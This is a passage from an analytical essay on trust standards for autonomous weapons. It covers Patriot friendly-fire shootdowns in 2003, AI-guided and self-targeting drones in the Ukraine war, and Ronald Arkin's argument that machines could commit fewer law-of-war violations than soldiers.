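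The two shootdowns may not account for every false alert in 2003, since crews may have rejected some. They amount to about one per 20,000 friendly flights and two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Ding counts three in 12 by including a case in which a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 but the battery didn't fire, and the F-16's pilot destroyed it.

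Nine of the 11 engagements were against ballistic missiles, and a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after a false ballistic missile track. That leaves the Tornado as the only target that Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war, and that engagement was a mistake. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it supports the British view that the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was likely to fire.

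Counting each flight once also makes the task look easier than it was. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 200 false alarms. A trust standard that sets a maximum error rate therefore has to specify whether it applies to flights, radar observations or shots fired, and how much friendly traffic to expect.

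### Harm before anyone corrects it

Scharre considers both the probability of an error and how much harm a system can do before someone corrects it. The harm depends on the system's weapons, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel, how much ammunition it carries, and how long people take to notice the problem and act.

He compares three weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor, with the same error rate, but cause different amounts of harm. A Harpy that mistakes a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar can make only one wrong attack, because it destroys itself in the process. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of them. If an operator had to approve each shot, the same drone might make one wrong attack before the operator noticed and stopped it.

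Commanders had ten days to respond between the two Patriot shootdowns. Their response helped to cause the second, because they left the system in automatic mode and an order to prepare led to a launch. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. By luck, no more came, so the restriction did no harm. Correcting a weapon's behaviour can take several attempts, and switching it off can leave people unprotected.

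Scharre is also concerned that identical systems can repeat the same error. For example, 60 batteries might each have a one in a thousand chance of firing on a given friendly aircraft if it flies past. If their errors are independent, the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.06, and more than one is very unlikely. If a shared software flaw means they always fail together, the expected number is still 0.06, but there is a one in a thousand chance of 60 wrong engagements. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a trust standard needs a separate limit on how many weapons could fail at once.

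Scharre thinks people are less exposed to this danger because thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is generally true, but the Patriot crews were less diverse than his argument suggests, because they had learned the same drills, used the same displays and been told to trust the same software. Machines also have an advantage, since engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy.

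That advantage depends on someone installing the correction. In 1991 a Patriot in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because its clock had lost precision after running for a long time. Ding reports that specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

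Ding and Scharre disagree about whether such accidents can be prevented. Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which is that failures are inevitable in complex systems that leave little time between one failure and the next. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit this description fairly well. But the Army's tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had fixed the problem or added it to operator training. Ding blames a development process in which users were consulted only when the design was nearly finished.

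I find Ding more convincing about the Tornado.

Its loss followed from faults the Army had already seen in tests and exercises. A trust standard should therefore require more than a good average. A buyer should also refuse a weapon with a known fault that can make it attack friendly forces, until someone has fixed the fault or restricted the weapon's use.

### Protecting a bounded area

Defenders of automatic air defence can reply that it is a special case because the attacker sets the pace, the weapon fires only at things coming towards it, and the alternative may be no defence at all. American policy partly reflects this argument by exempting some supervised defences of bases and ships from its special senior review. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, because people approving each shot could not keep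 up.

The nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 support this defence. Whether it justifies firing on an alert depends on the share of alerts that are true. Suppose that a missile kills five people if it gets through, that a mistaken shot kills two aircrew, and that interceptors never miss. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, about 71 percent of alerts are true, and firing on an alert saves 3.6 lives on average and takes 0.6. At 1 in 1,000, only 20 percent are true, and firing saves about 1.0 life and takes 1.6. The purpose is equally defensive in both cases, but firing on every alert saves more lives than it takes only at the lower false alarm rate.

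The result also depends on who might be in the area. If the false alerts came from airliners with 150 people aboard, firing on every alert would be indefensible even at the lower false alarm rate. If the incoming missile might carry chemical weapons, as coalition planners feared in 2003, firing would be easier to justify.

The only limit on the area a Patriot battery could fire into was the range of its missiles. Phalanx, by contrast, covers a small space close to a ship, which friendly pilots can usually avoid. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its own base. The British board found that the planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered the batteries' locations and range. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would reduce the number of aircraft a battery could mistake for missiles,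 whatever the quality of its software.

The argument from speed applies well to ballistic missiles but not to the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had time to wait. A force that relies on this argument should use automatic mode only for targets and periods that require it. Patriot made that difficult because, according to Hawley, its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

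After 2003, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Friendly fire since 2003

In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators survived. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that Navy investigators blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units. As in 2003, a force that expected missiles mistook a friendly jet for one, but the Navy's findings concern people and organisation more than automatic fire.

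Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another missile battery failure. But The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report from three unnamed sources that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace. If so, a pilot made the same mistake three times before anyone corrected it, and Scharre's point about harm before correction applies to people as well.

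On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz, and Central Command's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The pilot was rescued. None of these cases shows that automatic mode caused a shootdown, and we cannot tell from them whether people do better or worse than Patriot did without knowing the number of friendly flights and engagements. They do show that having a person decide when to fire does not remove the base-rate problem when friendly aircraft are flying in the same airspace as incoming missiles and drones.

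## Drones in Ukraine that attack after the radio link is lost

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian attack that year on abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. A Russian drone team appeared to have moved into the buildings. One Ukrainian pilot sent two ordinary attack drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. A second pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter made by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa and his navigator checked the camera picture against a digital map, agreed on a building, and flipped a switch that gave control to the drone's software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but continued its attack and exploded against an outer wall.

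Lipa had time to check his target, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who could still control their missiles but had little time to think. But once the Bumblebee lost its signal, he could no longer control it. Although a person had picked its target, the drone was an out-of-the-loop weapon from then until it hit the wall.

### How jamming breaks control

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera and steers with a hand-held controller. This takes two radio links, one for commands to the drone and one for video back to the pilot. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies these links use, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

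Jammers usually stand close to whatever they protect, so the pilot's signal weakens as the drone approaches its target while the jammer's grows stronger. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. If both transmitters have the same power, then at the drone:

jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose that the pilot is 5 kilometres from the target and the jammer is right beside it. When the drone is halfway there, the two signals are equally strong. At 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is about 2,400 times as strong. A better antenna or a more robust signal delays the failure, but the ratio keeps rising until impact. Terrain can also block the pilot's signal, because a diving drone can drop out of the pilot's line of sight. The link therefore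 tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which radio jammers cannot affect. Another is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells it as Underdog, a small module that fits other manufacturers' drones. The pilot flies as usual until the drone is near the target, then places a square cursor over the target, checks a magnified picture in the corner of the screen, and selects "pixel lock" to hand control to the software.

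Early Underdog modules could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. For a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour, this increases the time under software control from about 14 seconds to 72. NORDA's test pilot repeatedly took back control just before the drone would have hit a company car, but nobody can do this once jamming cuts the radio link.

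### Tracking, recognising and searching

Manufacturers and journalists use "autonomous targeting" for software that does quite different jobs. The simplest kind tracks a patch of image. It stores the small square of pixels that the pilot marked, looks in the next frame for the square that most resembles it, and steers to keep that square in view. A basic tracker could measure the resemblance like this:

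mismatch = sum of (brightness of each new pixel − brightness of the matching stored pixel)²

The tracker selects the position with the smallest mismatch and repeats the calculation many times a second. The calculation is the same whether the square shows a tank, a shed or a bus. When NORDA's test pilot turned his drone towards the van he was sitting in, the screen briefly showed an option to lock on to the van.

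Such a tracker loses its target easily. If a car drives into shadow, its pixels darken, and a patch of the sunlit road behind it may become the best match. The lock can also drift from a vehicle to the wall behind it.

More advanced software recognises the marked object again after losing sight of it. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes AI vision modules that cost about $70 each. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the modules can keep tracking a vehicle passing through shadow or a soldier among trees. But this software can also mistake one object for another. If an army lorry drives behind a row of trees and a similar civilian lorry comes out at the other end, it may follow the civilian one.

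Recognition also allows a much longer delay between a person's choice of target and the attack. In a trial in western Ukraine, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used them to find the car. According to the Kyiv Independent, this could extend last-mile targeting to a hundred kilometres or more. A person would still have chosen the car, but other people could get into it before the attack drone arrived.

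When a drone searches for a class of object, people choose an area or a route and a list of object types instead of marking a particular object. A detector then examines each camera frame, draws boxes around things it has learned to recognise, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The drone attacks when a box with a permitted label scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the drone find more camouflaged tanks, but also makes it attack more tractors by mistake. Much of the visual software in Ukrainian drones builds on free detectors such as YOLOv8.

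Under the American definitions, a drone that tracks or recognises a marked object is normally semi-autonomous, and one that searches for a class of objects is autonomous.

### Hit rates and who reports them

Terminal guidance seems to have made drones much more likely to hit their targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent, but the improvement from 10 percent would be seven- to eightfold.

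The think tank also reports that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, because a unit with success rate *p* needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. At 75 percent, that is about 1.3 drones, while eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of about 12 percent.

Azhnyuk gave a similar figure for one brigade using his company's products, a rise from 20 to 80 percent. He sells the modules, and he called the results preliminary. The CSIS paper draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, so its figure may not be independent of claims like his. Neither source gives the number of launches or describes a comparison between matched units. The figures would overstate the improvement if the best brigades received the modules first, and understate it if units saved the modules for heavily jammed targets.

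A captain in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This could be true even if the higher hit rates are correct, because a skilled pilot with a clear picture may beat the software, while the software may beat a novice or a pilot who has lost the video feed. The human baseline for these drones therefore depends on the pilot's skill and the amount of jamming. "Success" is also loosely defined, since CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect hits within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

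A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the chosen target, not whether that target was the right one. Suppose that pilots mark the wrong object in 5 of every 100 launches and that the software hits right and wrong targets equally often. Raising the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent then raises the number of hits per 100 launches from 20 to 80, and the number of hits on wrong targets from one to four. Wrong targets still account for 5 percent of hits, but the unit hits four times as many of them unless it launches fewer drones.

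Better guidance does reduce another danger, because only 20 of the 100 drones now miss and land somewhere else, where they may or may not explode. How much that helps civilians depends on what surrounds the target. At Borysivka the Bumblebee hit the building its crew had picked, but it was unclear whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also judges terminal guidance by hits. In September 2026 it reported on a trial of seven manufacturers' drones, held with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. To pass, a team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026) reports that six of the seven passed and that the ministry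 recommended their systems for purchase. According to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), one purpose of such trials is to buy the most effective systems as quickly as possible.

A test of this kind is a sensible way to choose a guidance module quickly, but a weak basis for trusting one. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. The pass mark also doesn't penalize locking on to the wrong target, such as a bus. This matters less while a pilot chooses each target, because the pilot is supposed to notice the mistake.

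Drones that search for their own targets have no pilot to identify them. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, was an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is that most of Ukraine's enormous stock of drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar also suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in drones.

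### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The claim that Ukraine has already used such drones to kill comes from New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026). The magazine spoke to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He described a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions in "Terminator mode". He said they had no link to their operators, sent back no video, and were to attack anything they found in a given area.

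Operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the results and found that the ten AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

Very little of this has outside support. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers died in this way. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it is unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy may well be telling the truth, but he is a single source, and he supplies this kind of technology.

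Even if his account is accurate, the results were modest. If each drone could attack once, the ten could have made ten attacks, but the inspection found only two soldiers and a truck, and one explosion could have hit all three. The other drones may have crashed, missed, found nothing, or hit something that the later flights did not see. These results do not support Kokhanovskyy's boast that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead." One academic who spoke to the magazine concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

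The inspection could not establish an error rate either. A camera that arrives after an attack may show two bodies in uniform, but not whether one of the soldiers was already wounded or trying to surrender. It would probably also miss a civilian who had died inside a building. The attacking drones recorded nothing that anyone could review, so the number of false engagements was unknown.

An older claim conflicts with *New Scientist*'s "first time". In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that carries an explosive charge. The panel described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

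The panel documented the Kargu-2 in Libya but did not say that one had killed anyone while operating autonomously, and it published no evidence of the mode in which the drones had flown. Many news outlets still reported the Libyan case as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. STM's chief executive later said that the drone attacks only after an operator presses a button. In Ukraine, a developer described how the weapons were used, but nobody has published evidence of the deaths.

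### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. About half a dozen Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia mass-produces, flew towards the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near a petrol station and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation based on the work of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who believed the drone had been choosing its final target without a pilot.

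Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group transmitted radio signals. Radio silence alone would not rule out a pilot, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but a drone without an antenna could hardly receive them. Together, these facts strongly suggest that nobody could redirect or stop these drones after launch.

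Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers inside. The American company Nvidia sells these for robotics and computer vision at a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling the computers in Russia but said they are widely available through resellers.

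The Russians had not encrypted the computer. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. The investigators used this data to reconstruct the flight. A crew programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the software was to look for objects such as propane tanks and dive at one. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

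Some of this is inference. The list of object classes shows what the software could attack, but not what it had selected on this flight or whether it had detected a tank before the crash. Meduza notes that the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The investigators also work for one side in the war, though Nvidia's confirmation supports their account of the hardware.

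According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station as the target, and the software only had to pick a point within it. Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) can give the impression that the software chose the station. Under the American directive, such a drone might even count as semi-autonomous, if the tanks at one station are considered a specific group of targets that an operator selected. Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

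The three people died because the drone hit a building on its way to a target that its crew had chosen, not because software mistook them for soldiers.

If the recognition and flight software had worked perfectly, the drone would have dived at propane tanks in a city, and the explosion might have killed more people. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military objective. A trust standard based only on how accurately a drone recognises objects would therefore cover neither the bad flying nor the bad choice of target.

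Investigators could read the target list only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. CSIS reports that encrypting drone software helps Ukraine keep its technological lead by making the systems hard to copy. Encryption also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a drone was looking for. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs with which to judge an attack.

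### Necessity and what a commander can know

Ukraine's defenders often justify these weapons on grounds of military necessity. In the law of war, this principle permits the force needed to defeat an enemy unless another rule forbids it. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That is plausible as a prediction, but even a country fighting for survival is legally bound to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

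The practical argument for these drones is that jammers protect the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers and air-defence systems. Russia has roughly three times Ukraine's manpower, and drone pilots are targets too, as the Russian team at Borysivka was. If a drone cannot finish its attack alone, Ukraine may have to send more drones, fire heavier explosives or put more soldiers at risk.

A good argument for terminal guidance is that the pilot has already seen the target and judged the surroundings, and gives up control for perhaps a minute because the enemy has cut the radio link. Someone may still walk up to the target in that minute, but an artillery crew accepts a similar risk with every shell. The argument is weaker where a fibre-optic drone would work, since the cable keeps the pilot in control. But cables can snag and they limit the drone's range, so they are not always an alternative.

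Jamming does much less to justify a drone that searches for a class of target. It explains why a pilot cannot steer through the last few hundred metres, but not why nobody picked the target before that. A commander would need a further reason, such as that the target is beyond the reach of any link or stays hidden until after launch. A shortage of pilots is another possible reason, with strong appeal for Ukraine. Azhnyuk sees full autonomy as a way to multiply the country's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". But this is an argument about scale, and it would apply just as well without jamming.

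Before launching a searching drone, a commander can judge the area it will search but not the particular object it will attack. The reconnaissance used to judge the area starts to go out of date immediately. Suppose a surveillance drone shows no civilian vehicles in an area, and such vehicles enter independently at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is e^(−*rt*).

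| Time since the last look | One vehicle every two hours | Two vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 14% |
| 3 hours | 22% | 0.2% |

The first column of percentages might describe a small area with one farm track, and the second a larger area crossed by several roads. Limits on time and area reinforce each other, because the chance that a civilian has entered depends on the entry rate multiplied by the time elapsed, and a smaller area usually has a lower entry rate. If the area is empty of civilians, a drone with even a poor detector has none to attack, but after three hours over busy roads, civilians' safety depends on the detector's accuracy.

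Small quadcopters can fly only briefly before their batteries run down, a limit that long-range drones don't share. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select targets, because they spend too long flying over Russian cities.

An area limit works only if the drone stays inside the area. During the trial with the parked car, light rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. Its operators could have intervened but chose to wait. A drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour covers 20 kilometres in that time. Satellite navigation would help, but an enemy that jams the control link can often jam satellite signals too.

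Decoys weaken the case for an attack because they reduce its expected military advantage without reducing the danger to people living nearby. Suppose that a Russian unit parks four dummy missile launchers beside a real one and that a drone cannot tell them apart. The drone has a one in five chance of attacking the real launcher, so the expected advantage is a fifth of what it would be if the real launcher had been identified. An attack that would be proportionate against an identified launcher may not be proportionate against an object that is probably a dummy.

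CSIS reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps improving its deceptions. The enemy is deliberately causing a distribution shift, so a commander may know how the software performed against last month's decoys but not how it will perform against today's.

Civilian vehicles are a harder problem because armies use them too. Both sides in Ukraine drive ordinary cars, vans and lorries to the front. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly hit a truck, and NORDA's list of early hits also includes trucks. Distinction depends on what people are using a vehicle for, so a drone that recognised every truck by its appearance without error would still attack one that was delivering bread. A commander can avoid much of this problem by limiting the target list to tanks, howitzers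 and similar equipment, but the drones would then leave most supply vehicles alone.

The case for letting drones search for targets is probably strongest in the air. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian airliners since 2022, and a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, has nobody aboard. Interceptor drones have to catch it quickly while it manoeuvres, and Bondar thinks software can do this better than a pilot on a delayed link. UNITED24 Media reports success rates as high as 95 percent with AI assistance. Friendly aircraft would still be at risk, as they were from Patriot, and so would people under the falling debris. But a false alert on a village road may kill a family, while one over an empty field at night usually just wastes an interceptor.

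### Deployment in late 2026

Terminal guidance is now routine in the war. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules. In September 2026, Шподарева reports, the Ministry of Defence said that its forces were using more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision system and that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, so the share of attacks that the software now guides cannot be worked out from the increase.

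Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to their manufacturer. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Khartiia brigade uses them with AI that can pick out a target from a database, lock on and guide the drone to impact. They can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. This comes close to searching for a class of target, although being able to fly without a pilot does not show how often soldiers use the drones that way.

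Drones that choose their own targets are at an earlier stage of development. CSIS had found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, mainly because the AI was not good enough, but by summer 2026 both armies were testing them. Russia began test flights of its AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia in May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from the Ukrainian tests had been reported by late August.

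Russia appears to be extending the technology to larger weapons, although the evidence is uneven. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin computer in the new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The computer could select targets, but it could also just navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as American Tomahawk missiles did with older electronics in the 1980s. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* treats it as established that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep going after losing their link. It relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

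The Ukrainian ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Officials at the June press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

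## Ronald Arkin's benchmark: fewer violations than human soldiers

Ukraine's defenders justify self-targeting drones mostly by military need. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long defended autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he doubted that a machine could ever behave perfectly in battle but was convinced that it could behave better than soldiers. His argument has five steps:

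1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers break the laws of war, even when they have had training.
3. Some causes of these violations, such as fear, anger, revenge and self-preservation, need not exist in a machine.
4. A machine could therefore break the law less often than soldiers would in comparable circumstances.
5. Fewer violations would mean fewer civilian deaths, so such machines are worth developing.

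In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin proposed as a baseline that a machine should break the law less often than human soldiers while still carrying out its mission. The second condition is needed because a weapon that never fired would never break the law. If a machine could meet both conditions, he thought there might even be a moral imperative to use it. He expected this to happen "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

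### What a machine would and would not remove

Arkin's best example is self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb may shoot because waiting could be fatal. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait. Waiting would probably have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. But if a robot is guarding a barracks, holding its fire puts the soldiers inside at risk.

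Arkin also hopes that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. But criteria written in advance can cause similar errors in software, as they did when the Patriot computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile.

His remaining reasons are that robots will have better sensors, will combine information faster, and could report violations by the soldiers around them. Most of these advantages don't require the robot to decide when to fire. An unarmed robot could report violations just as well, and a person with a working link to the robot and enough time could use its better sensors.

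Arkin lists revenge, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing among the causes of war crimes, and a machine would have none of these. He also lists unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure for a high body count, all of which could still affect a machine through the people who set it up. For example, a commander who wants more kills can lower the level of certainty that the software requires before it attacks.

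Some civilians are killed deliberately, as a punishment or to help the war effort. Arkin answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But some people who write target lists do think this way, and a soldier can refuse an order that a machine would carry out. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, notes that people in war have disobeyed orders for a greater good and have spared enemies they were allowed to kill. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had had the opportunity. Historians dispute the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines also removes a restraint.

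### The survey of 2006

Arkin's main recent evidence that soldiers break the rules is a survey of American troops in Iraq. In the late summer of 2006, an Army team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines to assess their mental health and the care available. The results appeared in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. The table shows some of the answers. The figures on torture come from the newspaper and the rest from Arkin.

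| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These answers are disturbing, but most concern attitudes. The most detailed figures on behaviour come from *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011). Of the 1,320 soldiers, 37 percent said they had insulted or cursed at noncombatants, 13 percent said they had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily, and 6 percent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone. The published figures do not always match. Warner and colleagues report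 that 44 percent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while Arkin's figure implies 55 percent, and neither explains the difference.

The behaviours that Warner and colleagues list do not include killing, so their survey gives no human rate of false engagements to compare with a machine's. An armed drone would score better than soldiers on the question about kicking people simply because it does not kick, without being any safer.

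The percentages also count soldiers rather than acts. A soldier who meets ten civilians a day for nine months has about 2,700 encounters. If 6 percent of such soldiers hit someone once, there would be one assault in 45,000 encounters. If they each did so fifty times, the rate would be one in 900. The survey result would be 6 percent in both cases.

Self-reports have further weaknesses. Some soldiers may have hidden misconduct even on an anonymous form, and they had to judge for themselves what had been "necessary". Warner and colleagues think this loose wording encouraged honesty, but it also means two soldiers who did the same thing could give different answers. Arkin's older evidence is even harder to turn into a rate. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans that combined men who had seen atrocities with men who had taken part in killing noncombatants, so one murder watched by thirty men could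 be counted thirty times.

The survey also comes from a different kind of war. American troops in Iraq were fighting insurgents among civilians, whereas Arkin would reserve autonomous weapons for narrow missions in wars between states. In a later piece in *Communications of the ACM*, he gives the examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. How soldiers treated civilians on patrol in Iraq is weak evidence of how often they would shoot the wrong person on those missions.

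The survey is good evidence that misconduct was common, which is enough for Arkin's second step. But his fourth step requires an error rate for a particular task, which the survey doesn't provide.

### Ninety minutes of training

Human soldiers' conduct can also change. After the survey, the US Army said in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that it had added more battlefield ethics to its training. But by the next survey, in mid-2007, the Army still had no systematic programme for teaching it, and the 2,195 soldiers who took part reported about as much misconduct as before.

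The commanding general of one American division in Iraq then ordered his own training programme. Soldiers watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them with their own leaders, for 60 to 90 minutes in total. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed in one brigade before the training with 421 surveyed three to four months after it.

The share reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. The share reporting that they had hit or kicked a noncombatant fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 percent.

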